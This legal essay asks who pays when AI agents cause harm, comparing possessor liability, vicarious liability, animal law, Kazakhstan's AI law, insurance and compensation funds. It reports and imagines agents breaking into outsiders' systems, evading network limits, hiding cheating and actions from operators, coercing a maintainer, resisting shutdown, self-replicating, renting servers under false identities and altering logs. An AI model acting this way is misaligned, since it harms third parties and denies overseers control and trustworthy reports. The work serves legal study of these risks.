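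Anthropic could answer that AISI had switched off a safeguard meant for this danger. Anthropic said the safeguards on its publicly available model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If a customer removes the guard from a machine and someone loses a finger, the manufacturer has a much better defence than if it had sold the machine without one. But Anthropic had let AISI, a trusted testing partner, remove the filters, and knew that the tests would involve hacking. On balance, AISI is the more natural possessor because it had most of the control over how its agents were used.

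The factory would probably have had to prove negligence, since no English strict-liability rule clearly covers AI. AISI is part of the government, but the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the Crown for wrongs by its staff and for breaches of duties that come with the "possession or control of property". The institute's own report would help the factory, because in it AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no live monitoring designed for this test. AISI could point out that other evaluators commonly made the same choices.

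Possession can be harder to assign when different organisations build and run a test. Anthropic has described four other incidents, all in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Under a strict-liability rule, whoever was running the evaluation would be the possessor and could not avoid liability by proving that the connection was a mistake. A negligence case would centre on the mistake, and the partner might be the main defendant if it had caused the error.

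### Employees and frolics

The main alternative to possessor liability is to treat an AI agent less like a car and more like an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was not careless. This liability depends on what the worker did wrong, whereas a possessor's liability depends on the danger of the thing possessed.

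An employer is not liable for everything an employee does. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a pedestrian in London, and the cart's owner argued that his servants had no business in that street. The judge told the jury that the owner was liable if the servants had made a detour while working for him, but not if the driver was "on a frolic of his own".

Disobedience alone does not make an employee's act a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the driver of a horse-drawn bus pulled across the road to block a rival and overturned the rival's bus. The company had expressly forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses, but the court still held it liable because the driver was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. Similarly, under the Third Restatement of Agency, the American summary of this area of law, an act falls outside the scope of employment if it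 is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

Agency law applies to AI agents only by analogy. Kolt quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. Software is not a person and cannot agree to anything. Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret.

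If courts borrowed the rule anyway, they would rarely find that an AI agent was on a frolic, because agents usually exceed their instructions while trying to complete their tasks, unlike a driver who makes a detour to visit friends. AISI concluded that this was basically why its agents acted as they did. On that reasoning, the attack on the GitHub project was within the scope of the agent's "employment", and *Limpus* suggests that an express ban on attacking outsiders would not have changed this.

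*Acting with AI* reaches a different result by looking at authorisation instead of purpose. It uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where an agent changes its intermediate goals, or starts using tools in ways nobody has checked, without asking the user to confirm. It compares drift to a frolic and links it to strict product liability, which shifts attention from the user to the company that made the agent. The record of the interaction would show where the agent left the authorised plan. By this definition, the purchasing agent had drifted when it broke into the wholesaler's system, even though it was still looking for cheap fish.

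This gives developers a good reason to build agents that stop and ask before doing anything drastic. But the boundary is hard to apply. The paper treats the Davos case as joint planning, in which the human sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, rather than as a typical case of drift, although that agent did not ask before agreeing to the sponsorship either. If any unconfirmed step counts as drift, users escape liability for most of what agents do, since people use agents to avoid confirming every step. Courts in the older cases avoided this problem by asking whose business the worker was doing.

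### Where the two approaches name different defendants

The table compares the approaches for an operator that runs its own agent. The middle column assumes a strict-liability rule covers the agent as a dangerous source, and the last treats the agent as an employee under the common-law rules.

| What the agent does | Possession | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a stranger's system to finish its task and ruins the stranger's stock | Operator | Operator |
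| Drops its task and sabotages a stranger's machines for no purpose of the operator's | Operator | Nobody under the Restatement's purpose test, but the operator if a court follows *Bushey* |
| Damages property in a way that a careful human worker could not have avoided | Operator | Nobody |
| Tricks a stranger into sending money to the operator | Usually nobody, because the loss is purely financial | Operator |

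The court in *Bushey* (second row) asked whether the damage arose from risks characteristic of the employer's activity, and did not require the sailor to have been serving his employer. This test brings vicarious liability much closer to strict liability for a dangerous thing.

The third row reflects a limit on vicarious liability. An employer is usually liable only if the employee committed a wrong, so a court would have to decide what counts as a wrong by software. It could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. That test is easy to apply to a break-in, but harder to apply to an error that no human would make.

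The employment approach helps victims because they don't have to show that the agent was dangerous. The wholesaler could avoid arguing over whether a tool for buying fish belongs in the same legal category as explosives. Vicarious liability can also cover harm to money or reputation. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Anthropic describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. The agent's operator had reportedly let it propose code and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. A rule about dangerous things would probably not cover the damage to the maintainer's reputation, but an employer can be liable when an employee defames someone in the course of the job.

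Treating AI agents as employees would help victims much less in Germany than in England or the United States, because a German employer can escape liability for an employee's wrong by proving that it took care in choosing and supervising that person. The keeper of a German car has no such defence.

### A harmless task for someone else's agent

The restaurant owner in the original case is harder to classify than the chain, because he only subscribes to the deployer's agent. He asked for something harmless and could not inspect the agent's methods. But the agent was working for him, and it would not have dealt with the wholesaler without his request.

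In Russia, a customer who leases a lorry without a driver is liable, but the lessor stays liable if it supplies a crew. The answer for an AI agent could depend on which lease the subscription more closely resembles. The restaurant owner set the task, while the deployer supplied the equivalent of both the lorry and the driver, so the subscription could count as a lease with a crew. However, no human crew works for the deployer on each task, so a court could also see the agent as a machine that the customer operates alone.

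French precedents support both answers. The customer on the guided quad bike ride acquired custody, but a company that hires out a vehicle with a driver keeps it. Because the owner of a thing is presumed to have custody of it, the deployer would have to prove that custody passed to the restaurant owner. It will struggle to do so if it can watch what its agents do and cut them off.

German law would probably treat the deployer as the keeper, just as it treats a rental company as the keeper of a car that a customer takes for the weekend. The restaurant owner might pay for the service for years, like the lessee under a long-term lease, but he doesn't maintain the agent or choose the model it runs on. Under the English definition he is not a keeper, because he neither owns nor possesses the agent. Of these categories, only the European experts' front-end operator clearly includes him.

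Employment law has dealt with a similar problem for workers on loan. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The contract said the driver was the firm's servant during the hire. The House of Lords still held the harbour authority liable, because the firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. Likewise, the restaurant owner told the agent what to buy, but the deployer had largely determined how it bought things. The decision suggests that a deployer could not escape a stranger's claim just by writing in its terms that the agent works for the customer.

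A user can take more control over how the agent does its task. Suppose the deployer's agent normally asks for permission before it enters a new website, and the restaurant owner turns this off because the questions annoy him. He still didn't ask for a break-in, but he removed a check that could have prevented it. In France, that would strengthen the case that he had custody of the agent, and it could count as carelessness anywhere. It would matter less in Germany, where the deployer would still be paying for the agent's upkeep.

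The size of the risk also favours holding the deployer liable. Suppose one task in 10,000 goes wrong and causes €100,000 of damage, an average of €10 per task. A deployer whose agents carry out a million tasks a year can expect about 100 such accidents and can cover them by adding €10 to the price of each task. A restaurant that gives its agent 200 tasks a year has roughly a 2% chance of a €100,000 bill, which might put it out of business. The restaurant could buy insurance, but the deployer, unlike any single restaurant, can learn from all 100 accidents and make the agent safer for every customer.

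## Who answers when an AI system evades oversight and nobody can stop it?

The deployer could still have shut down the purchasing agent when it broke into the wholesaler's system. An AI system is beyond anyone's control when it keeps running and no person can direct or stop it. This can happen even though somebody could nearly always unplug the computer it runs on, because the people who know about the system may not know which computer that is, and the computer's owner may not know the system is there.

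Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that modern law either traces harm done by an object back to a person or treats it as an "act of god", like a lightning strike. An AI system that nobody controls has little in common with lightning, because somebody trained it and somebody started it. It is less clear whether either of them still possesses the system when it causes harm.

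### How close present systems come

No publicly reported AI system appears to have evaded oversight to the point where nobody could stop it. The closest case is probably the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the United Nations, examined the incident that September in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The agents also got past network restrictions, compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. No human directed the individual steps.

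OpenAI never lost the ability to switch these agents off. *On the Loose*, a commentary on the incident, notes that the model weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, and that the agents neither copied themselves nor looked for other computers to run on. The UN panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it warns that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The panel's earlier assessment, from July, found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

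Models have also copied themselves to other machines in tests, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), though the most capable ones may need specialised hardware that few computers have. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicts in *Sovereign Agents* that if agents that survive outside human control "are not already possible, they will be soon" (quoted in Hermes, *Guilty On Two Counts*, 2026).

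### The system stays where it is but hides what it does

Suppose a logistics company runs an AI agent on its own servers to plan deliveries. The agent also starts breaking into suppliers' systems and damaging their equipment, but it reports only the deliveries to the company.

Like the restaurant chain whose agent exceeded its instructions, the company is still the possessor under every test based on control over use, because it could switch the servers off at any moment and leaves them running only because it sees no reason not to. None of these tests requires the possessor to know what the thing is doing. Similarly, under English law, if a dog slips out at night, kills a neighbour's sheep and returns by morning, its keeper is normally liable even if he had no idea.

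The company could argue that the agent's deception was an outside event it could not have prevented. That argument should fail because the deception came from the system the company was running, just as a brake failure comes from the lorry itself and doesn't excuse its keeper.

Concealment matters much more if the victim has to prove fault. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. A company might therefore take every reasonable precaution and still not notice a loss of control for weeks.

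Suppose the agent does €2,000 of damage a day for 50 days, and a careful company would have noticed after 30. Under a negligence rule, the company owes €40,000 for the last 20 days, and the suppliers bear the other €60,000. Under strict liability, it owes the full €100,000. Monitoring that caught the agent after ten days would save the company €80,000 under strict liability but only €40,000 under negligence, because it owes nothing for the first 30 days. Strict liability therefore gives the company more reason to pay for monitoring above the usual standard.

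### A copy on a stranger's computers

Now suppose the agent copies itself, including its model weights, onto a university's computers. The logistics company discovers the break-ins and shuts down the original, but the copy carries on. A university is a more likely host than a household because it may have the specialised hardware a large model needs.

Nobody controls the copy's use. The company cannot reach it, and the university doesn't know it exists. The university is the easiest party for a victim to find, since the network addresses lead to it, but it is a poor candidate for possessor. The Russian test requires the possessor to be using the source of danger, and the university isn't using the copy. In the terms of German law, the university is not running the copy on its own account, even though it pays for the electricity.

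In the English criminal case *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court held that a man did not possess illegal images that his web browser had saved automatically, because he did not know that the browser kept copies. A law on civil liability could define possession differently. But the usual reasons for strict liability hardly apply to someone who unknowingly hosts a copy of an AI system, because that person gains nothing from the copy and has no reason to insure against it.

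The university faces a greater risk of liability in France, where the rule on custody covers almost every kind of object. A victim could argue that the computer did the damage, and the law presumes that its owner has custody of it. The university could reply that the copy had deprived it of use, direction and control of the computer, as the thief in Nancy deprived Dr Franck of his car. This reply is good to the extent that the university couldn't have noticed, so it is weaker if the machines ran at full power all summer while the researchers were away.

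Once the university finds the copy, it has to act. In *Sedleigh-Denfield v O'Callaghan* (1940), a council had laid a drainage pipe on a religious order's land without permission. The pipe blocked and the land next door flooded. The House of Lords held the order liable because it knew about the pipe and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the flood. A university that found the copy and left it running would be in a similar position, liable for its own carelessness but not as the copy's possessor. If it disconnected the machine and kept the copy for investigators, it would resemble the neighbour who shuts an escaped tiger in his garage. The Animals Act does not make him the tiger's keeper for doing so.

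The last-keeper rule, which keeps the last possessor liable until somebody else takes over, would make the logistics company liable only if the agent moved to the university and left nothing behind, as a tiger does when it escapes. This agent made a copy that the company never held, and the copy is more like a wild boar born in the Forest of Dean, which has no last keeper. The company's liability would then depend on whether the agent deleted the original when it left, which makes no difference to anyone the agent harms.

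The law on farm animals suggests a better approach. The young of a domestic animal normally belong to the mother's owner, so if a cow escapes and has a calf on the moor, the farmer owns the calf and is its keeper under the Animals Act. A legislature could likewise treat whoever kept the original AI system as the last keeper of any copy it made of itself.

Whether that person is the operator or the developer depends on where the weights were. If the logistics company downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, the rule would point to the company. If the company only sent tasks to a model on the developer's servers, the weights must have left from those servers, and the rule would point to the developer. If only the agent's software spreads and it still depends on the developer's servers for the model, the developer can cut it off, so the system is not yet beyond control.

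*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses a hypothetical "Orphan AI" that breaks away from Parent, the company that made it. It argues that strict liability could hold Parent responsible even if Parent could not have foreseen the break or avoided it by careful programming. Because Parent both programmed and used the AI, the example does not help decide whether a developer or a separate operator should be responsible.

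### Computing power rented under a false name

A copy could also rent its own servers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the prospect of AI systems that fund and extend their own operation. Suppose the logistics company's agent earns money online, invents a customer called Anna Berg and rents servers in her name from a cloud company.

Unlike the university, the cloud company agreed to run something for a customer, earns a fee for it, and can end the service. It therefore has some of the benefit and control that the European experts looked for in an operator. But it would earn the same fee for hosting an ordinary website, and it does not decide what its customers do with the servers. In this respect it is more like a landlord, who does not become the keeper of a tenant's animal by renting out the barn that houses it.

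Under Russian law, the victim has a more technical argument. A lease can make the customer the lawful possessor of a dangerous source, but Anna Berg does not exist and an AI system cannot be a party to a contract. The agreement therefore transfers nothing, and the cloud company remains the lawful possessor of its servers. The victim would still have to persuade the court that the servers were the dangerous source, even though the danger came from the software.

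It would be easier to argue that the cloud company was careless. A court could ask whether the company checked customers' identities as well as its competitors did, and how quickly it reacted to complaints. If the false identity would have fooled any careful company and nobody complained, this claim fails too.

Some systems may have no single host to complain to. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) considers agents on decentralised infrastructure, which can be impossible to override because the infrastructure itself is. If thousands of independent machines keep an agent running, withdrawing one doesn't stop it, so it would be harsh to make each owner liable for everything the agent does. The person who put the agent there is a better defendant, because that person chose a place from which nobody could recall it. A court might well find that this was a negligent way to use the agent.

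The last-keeper rule again points to whoever last ran the system before it got away, but that person may be dead. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its servers and does harm years after its owner's death. They conclude that a search for a responsible person would fail.

The system may not become ownerless when its owner dies, because property usually passes to the heirs or, if there are none, often to the state. If the law treated the system as property, the heirs would be keepers under the English definition, since ownership is enough. They would probably not be possessors in France or Germany, because they have never decided anything about the system's use. An heir who has never heard of the system is about as poor a choice to answer for it as the university.

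The victim might at least get the money in the system's account. Alexander and colleagues explain that a court can hear a case against a thing whose owner is unknown, as in the American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), without treating the thing as a person. That would help only if the court reached the account before the system spent the money on servers.

### An Animals Act for AI agents

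*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) suggests a new law modelled on the Animals Act 1971. The paper is mostly about crimes that AI agents might organise, but this proposal fits escaped systems well. Krook compares releasing an agent "into the wild" with letting a wild animal loose. The user would be the agent's keeper, and would be liable for the harm it caused after they lost control of it if they had known it was dangerous. An agent might be dangerous because it had a record of criminal behaviour, lacked safeguards, or ran on an open model that nobody had properly tested.

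The Act is a sensible model because it was written for things that act on their own and sometimes get away. But Krook sees a weakness in it, because an agent may never have done anything dangerous before, and its user would then not know about the danger and so would not be liable.

That objection is less serious than it looks, because the Act requires the keeper's knowledge only for ordinary animals, not for dangerous species. Krook's version combines the two rules. A legislature could likewise designate certain models as dangerous based on tests. The keeper of an agent built on one of them would then be liable even if that agent had always behaved well.

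Even the rule for ordinary animals can cover rare behaviour. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), three horses were frightened at night, broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The keepers had not been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable, by three votes to two, because the keepers knew that horses can bolt when badly frightened. Similarly, a keeper who knew from published tests that a model sometimes attacks outsiders could be liable for an agent that had never done so before. A company that reads such tests would therefore be liable more often than a restaurant owner who doesn't.

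Choosing the user as keeper is harder to justify. Krook accepts that users cannot predict how an agent will act, and that none of the parties controls it completely. The user of a hosted agent may well have the least control. The restaurant owner, for example, could stop using the service but couldn't find a copy that had left the deployer's servers.

Under the Animals Act itself, he would not be the keeper, just as a visitor who pays to feed a zoo's tiger is not its keeper. Krook's proposal suits a user who downloads a model, runs it at home and perhaps removes its safeguards much better, because that person holds the weights and decides what happens to them.

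The comparison with animals also leaves out the developer. A developer's choices in training affect how likely a model is to escape and what it does afterwards, whereas a tiger has no designer for the Act to cover. Krook partly addresses this with a separate proposal for strict criminal liability for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole. That might deter developers, but a fine paid to the state would not compensate the victims.

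### Kazakhstan's duty of continuous control

Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with control more directly than most laws. Under Article 8, the "owner, possessor and/or user" must ensure continuous control over an AI system at every stage of its life, to an extent that depends on their role. The law defines "user" but not "owner" or "possessor", so courts will have to take those meanings from general civil law.

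Article 17 then divides AI systems into three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person always makes the final choice. At the middle level, the system decides but a person can correct or cancel the decision. At the highest level, correction or cancellation by a person is "completely excluded or technically impossible". The law does not ban such systems and leaves the rules for them to other legislation.

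The two articles are compatible if Article 8 requires continuous control over how a system is used, rather than over individual decisions that nobody can correct. A bank may be unable to reverse a trade that its software makes in a thousandth of a second, but it can limit the size of trades in advance and switch the software off afterwards. On this reading, the law allows people to run a system whose individual decisions they cannot control, but not one they can no longer switch off. This reading is not explicit in the text, and a court could interpret "control" more strictly.

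Other parts of the law deal less with systems that nobody can stop. Article 17 also rates systems' risk by what would happen if they broke down or stopped. Software that runs a power grid is high-risk because stopping it could cause an emergency. An agent whose shutdown would cause no harm could count as minimal-risk, even if it did great damage while running.

Article 18 requires owners and possessors to take immediate measures, including shutting a system down, but only when they identify a risk of a use the law prohibits, such as manipulating people or exploiting the vulnerable. Loss of control is not among the prohibited uses and would fall under the more general duties to manage risks and keep systems secure.

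Article 24, on liability, refers compensation claims to the Civil Code and insurance to other laws. It doesn't specify whether the owner, the possessor or the user is liable, and it doesn't itself make insurance compulsory. Rustembekova and Zhagalov (2026), in *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence*, point out that the Civil Code has no special rules on harm caused by AI. A victim could use the code's general rule on fault. If a court accepted that running the system was an activity that creates increased danger, the victim could also use the code's strict-liability rule for such activities, which resembles Russia's.

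The duty of continuous control may help most in a claim based on fault. A company that cannot say where its system is running has lost control of it, but the company would argue that it had done everything its role required. If courts treated every loss of control as a breach of Article 8, and every breach as fault, liability would be close to strict.

Article 21 of Kazakhstan's law makes owners and possessors, but not users, responsible for ensuring that the results of an AI system's activity comply with the law. The law's definition of "results" includes actions. This suggests suing the owner or possessor in a case where Krook would start with the user.

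Rustembekova and Zhagalov propose adding a paragraph to Article 917 of the Civil Code. It would require the owner or operator of an AI system to compensate for damage from its operation regardless of fault, unless they proved force majeure or the victim's intent. This would help the suppliers harmed by the agent running on the logistics company's own servers. It would not settle the case of the copy at the university, because a court would still have to decide whether the company was the copy's owner or operator. The proposal also covers every AI system, however harmless, and makes no exception for stolen systems.

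### Tracing a copy to its source

Even a clear rule about the last keeper is useless to a victim who cannot prove which model did the harm and whose copy it was. The evidence is usually in several places:

| Evidence | Who is likely to have it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | The victim | Which computers the attack came from |
| Customer and payment records | The cloud company | Who rented the computers, if the name is genuine |
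| The copy itself | The host | Which model it is |
| Logs from the original system | The operator or developer | Whether a copy left, and when |

The copy itself is the best evidence of which model it is. If it is unaltered, its weights will match the developer's file exactly. If somebody has retrained it, or it has changed its own weights, an expert may still recognise the original from the similarities. But if the copy has deleted itself, the victim has only a record of what it did, and several models may be capable of the same attack.

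Proving whose copy it was can be harder. Suppose 20 companies run identical copies of a downloaded model, one copy gets away, and nothing else distinguishes the companies. Each company then has a 5% chance of being the source. That is far below the standard of proof for causation, so the victim would lose against all 20, even though one of them was certainly the last keeper.

American courts have relaxed the rule for identical products. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women claimed that a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy had given them cancer. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and the women could not find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. The Supreme Court of California allowed them to claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. The argument for dividing liability this way is weaker for the 20 companies,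 because 19 of them never let a copy out, whereas every manufacturer in *Sindell* had sold the allegedly harmful drug.

The developer, by contrast, is the same whichever copy escaped. If the law made the developer liable, the victim would only have to identify the model. This is a good practical argument for developer liability, even for people who think the operator had more control. Existing law often gives victims no claim against the developer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in developers' liability.

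A developer that supplies its model to known customers could put a different hidden mark in each copy, like a serial number. Anyone who recovered a copy could then find out which customer had received it. This would not work for weights that anybody can download anonymously, and retraining might damage the mark.

Another possibility is a register that records who created each AI agent, with a new entry whenever an agent copies itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes one as part of a legal framework for agents that government departments use. It warns that no legal person can be identified as answerable for the acts of an unregistered copy. An agent that is evading oversight probably won't register its copies, but the original's entry would still be useful if the law made the registered person answer for unregistered copies too.

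The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise includes "traceable identity" and "auditability" among its principles for managing the risks of agents. Krook doubts that identifiers would deter agents, because anyone can start a new agent with a new identifier. This makes it harder to punish agents, but it matters less for compensating victims, who only need the old identifier to lead to a person. The bigger problem is that an escaped copy may have no identifier. Hosts could refuse to run agents without one, but this would not stop a copy that had entered a university's computers unnoticed.

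Krook also considers a case where the user is unknown and the logs are missing. Nobody could then show whether the agent had exceeded its instructions or the user had deliberately removed its safeguards, and both questions matter for criminal intent and negligence. Under strict liability, the victim could ignore them and focus on who possessed the agent. Krook notes that the only identifiable human may be someone the agent hired for a physical task. That person would rarely be the agent's possessor, but might have messages that reveal who was.

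A fairer way to deal with the 20 companies would be to make each show that its copy never left its network. The victim cannot inspect the companies' servers, but each company can log the large files that leave its network. Companies with good logs could clear themselves easily, which might leave only one or two for the victim to pursue. The companies would have to store the logs where the AI system could not change them, because a system that hides its actions from its operator may also alter the logs.

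## Which rules would keep someone liable when nobody is in control?

Victims may be able to learn from good logs which company let a copy of its AI system escape. They then need a rule that makes that company liable, and the company needs enough money to pay them. Some proposals specify who should pay, such as the last keeper, the developer or everyone in the supply chain. Others would make the victims' case easier to prove or ensure that there is money to compensate them. A few scholars would make the AI system itself liable.

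### What a developer gains from better security

Suppose a developer holds the weights of a dangerous model. Each year there is a 2% chance that someone steals them and causes $1 billion of harm. Extra security would cost $5 million a year and cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $20 million a year to $5 million, a reduction of $15 million, which is three times what the security costs.

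The developer may still not buy the security. If liability passes wholly to a thief who cannot pay, the developer saves nothing by preventing the theft. If the developer stays liable but is worth only $200 million, it cannot lose more than that in a theft. The security would then reduce its expected loss from $4 million a year to $1 million, and a company that considers only its own costs won't spend $5 million to save $3 million.

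Insurance can correct this. Suppose the law requires the developer to insure the full $1 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. Spending $5 million on the extra security then cuts the developer's premium from $20 million to $5 million. The table adds two variations. In one, the developer escapes liability if it proves a high degree of care, and a court accepts the extra security as proof. In the other, the insurer charges every developer the same premium.

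| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the security | Yearly cost with it, including the $5 million | Does it buy the security? | What victims receive after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the thief is liable | Nothing | $5 million | No | Nothing |
| Developer liable, no insurance | $4 million | $6 million | No | $200 million |
| Developer liable unless it proves high care, no insurance | $4 million | $5 million | No | $200 million |
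| Developer liable, full insurance priced on risk | $20 million | $10 million | Yes | $1 billion |
| Developer liable, full insurance at a flat premium | $20 million | $25 million | No | $1 billion |

An uninsured developer would need to be worth about $333 million before this security paid for itself. Many AI companies are worth far more than that, but a large company would face the same problem if the disaster were bigger.

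### The last keeper, the developer or the whole supply chain

Under a last-keeper rule for AI, whoever last ran a system before losing control of it would stay liable until somebody else took it over. Krook's proposal for an Animals Act for AI agents is a version of this rule in which the user is the keeper. A legislature would also have to extend the rule to copies the system makes of itself.

However, the last keeper may have very little money. A firm worth $2 million that runs a downloaded model would save only $30,000 a year in expected liability by cutting the annual risk of a disaster from 2% to 0.5%. But most drivers couldn't pay for a serious accident either, and the law makes them buy insurance instead of excusing them. If insurers refused to cover a small firm that wanted to run a very dangerous model, that might be a good reason for the firm not to run it.

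The developer is often richer, and it is easier to identify because it is the same whichever copy escaped. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states in July that would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. If several frontier developers contributed to one model, they would be jointly and severally liable, and would divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

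The Future of Life Institute's bill rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. It does not cover models built for a single task in a constrained environment. It would not help the wholesaler with the spoiled fish either, because it applies only to catastrophes, and the loss of fish in one cold store would not qualify.

Opponents of strict liability argue that it would discourage innovation. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, this is their best argument, but strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. On this view, a model that does more good than harm is still worth building.

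That reply works if the developer can charge for most of the good its model does. Suppose a model brings the public $100 million of benefits a year and causes $20 million of expected harm, but the developer earns only $15 million from it after other costs. Society is better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $5 million a year and withdraw it. Ramakrishnan worries about this gap between private and public benefit, which is widest for a developer that gives its weights away. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes narrows the gap, because the developer does not have to pay for every minor misuse.

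Full channelling, as in the nuclear treaties, would also bar claims against everyone except the developer. That is harder to justify for AI. Operators decide whether an agent has internet access and which safeguards to switch off, and they would have less reason to decide carefully if nobody could sue them. A model can also outlast its developer. If the company goes bankrupt in 2029 and a copy of its model wrecks a factory in 2031, full channelling would leave the factory's owner with no one to claim from.

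Joint liability, which the model AI law of the Commonwealth of Independent States also uses, gives victims a second source of money. Suppose an agent causes $1 billion of harm, and a court attributes 70% to a developer worth $200 million and 30% to a deployer worth $3 billion. If each paid only its own share, the victims would receive $500 million. Under joint liability they receive the full $1 billion, because the deployer must cover what the developer cannot pay.

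The deployer then pays $500 million more than its share, which is hard on a company that made the smaller mistake. Supporters of joint liability can answer that the deployer chose to work with this developer and could have checked whether the developer was insured, while the victims chose neither company. That argument is fair when the deployer is a large company but weaker when it is a restaurant.

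Contracts can leave small businesses worse off, since a powerful developer may insist that its customers reimburse it for any claims. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, based on product liability, would void such terms. In its advice to Congress, the Institute for Law & AI also combines joint liability with possible limits on powerful developers' use of these terms. It further recommends that the law always assign liability to a human being or company when a model acts without human oversight. These measures would stop a rich developer from passing on its liability, but they don't solve the problem of a developer that has no money to pay claims.

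### Making the developer prove its security

A legislature could copy Article 1242 of China's civil code and make a developer pay for harm done with stolen weights unless the developer proves it guarded them with a high degree of care. The European Commission's expert group recommended a milder version in 2019. If a company broke a safety rule, including a cybersecurity rule, and the kind of damage the rule was meant to prevent occurred, the company would have to disprove fault, causation or a defect.

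Developers might object that defending themselves would mean revealing how they guard their weights, which would help the next thief. But courts can hear such evidence in private, and an independent auditor could assess a developer's security before anything goes wrong. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors' reports would be useful evidence if they also covered how developers protect their weights.

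A reversed burden of proof mainly helps victims when the developer was careless and has the money to compensate them. If a thief defeats excellent security, the victims get nothing. That may be acceptable for a model that could cause only limited damage. It is much less acceptable for a model whose theft could cause a disaster, because compensation for the victims who need it most would depend on the thief's skill.

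### Insurance

The European experts thought compulsory insurance was more suitable when the possible harm was more frequent or severe, and when the operator was less likely to be able to pay for it. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have required operators of high-risk AI to have insurance.

The worked example assumed that an insurer knew the chance of a theft and how much security reduced it. Real insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate either number from. One flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An insurer that cannot tell good security from bad might charge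 every developer the same premium. Victims would still receive their money, but developers would have no reason to improve their security.

Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they had almost no accidents to learn from. American law now requires a nuclear plant to buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available in total. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up a body to inspect its members' plants, partly because an accident at one plant would hurt all the members.

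AI developers could pool their risks in the same way. Suppose ten developers like the one in the example agree that if one of them suffers a theft, they will share the $800 million it cannot pay. A member that buys the extra security saves itself $3 million a year and saves the other nine $12 million between them. No member would buy it alone, but the group gains by making it a condition of membership. The members would have to let outsiders inspect their defences, which rivals in a fast-moving industry may resist.

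Another way to deal with harm too large for a company to pay for is to charge the company more for accidents it can afford. The commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers should face consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Weil has proposed doing this through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

Suppose that near misses are ten times as common as disasters, so the developer in the example has a 20% chance of a near miss each year, and the extra security cuts this to 5%. If a court added $80 million to the damages for each near miss, the security would save the developer another $12 million a year on average. Added to the original $3 million, this equals the $15 million reduction in expected harm.

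Punitive damages for near misses work only if juries can tell how close an accident came to being a disaster. American courts might also reduce the award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $1 million of harm, an $80 million punitive award would be 80 times the compensation, so legislators would probably have to use a different penalty, such as a fine.

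### A compensation fund

All the rules so far require the victim to find someone who is liable or insured. A compensation fund can pay even if nobody knows whose copy did the damage. The European experts suggested funds for victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect the money. They also thought people seriously injured by a cybercrime might deserve the same public compensation as victims of violent crime.

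The United States Congress created a trust fund for oil spills. The fund is financed largely by a tax on each barrel of oil and can pay for the damage when nobody can identify the ship responsible. A similar fund for AI could charge developers according to the computing power they use or the capabilities of their models.

A levy of that kind is no lower for developers with good security, so careful companies would subsidise careless ones. The fund could reduce this problem by discounting the levy for developers that pass a security audit, and by recovering its payouts from the responsible company whenever it could identify one. It would then work rather like an insurer and have the same difficulty measuring risk.

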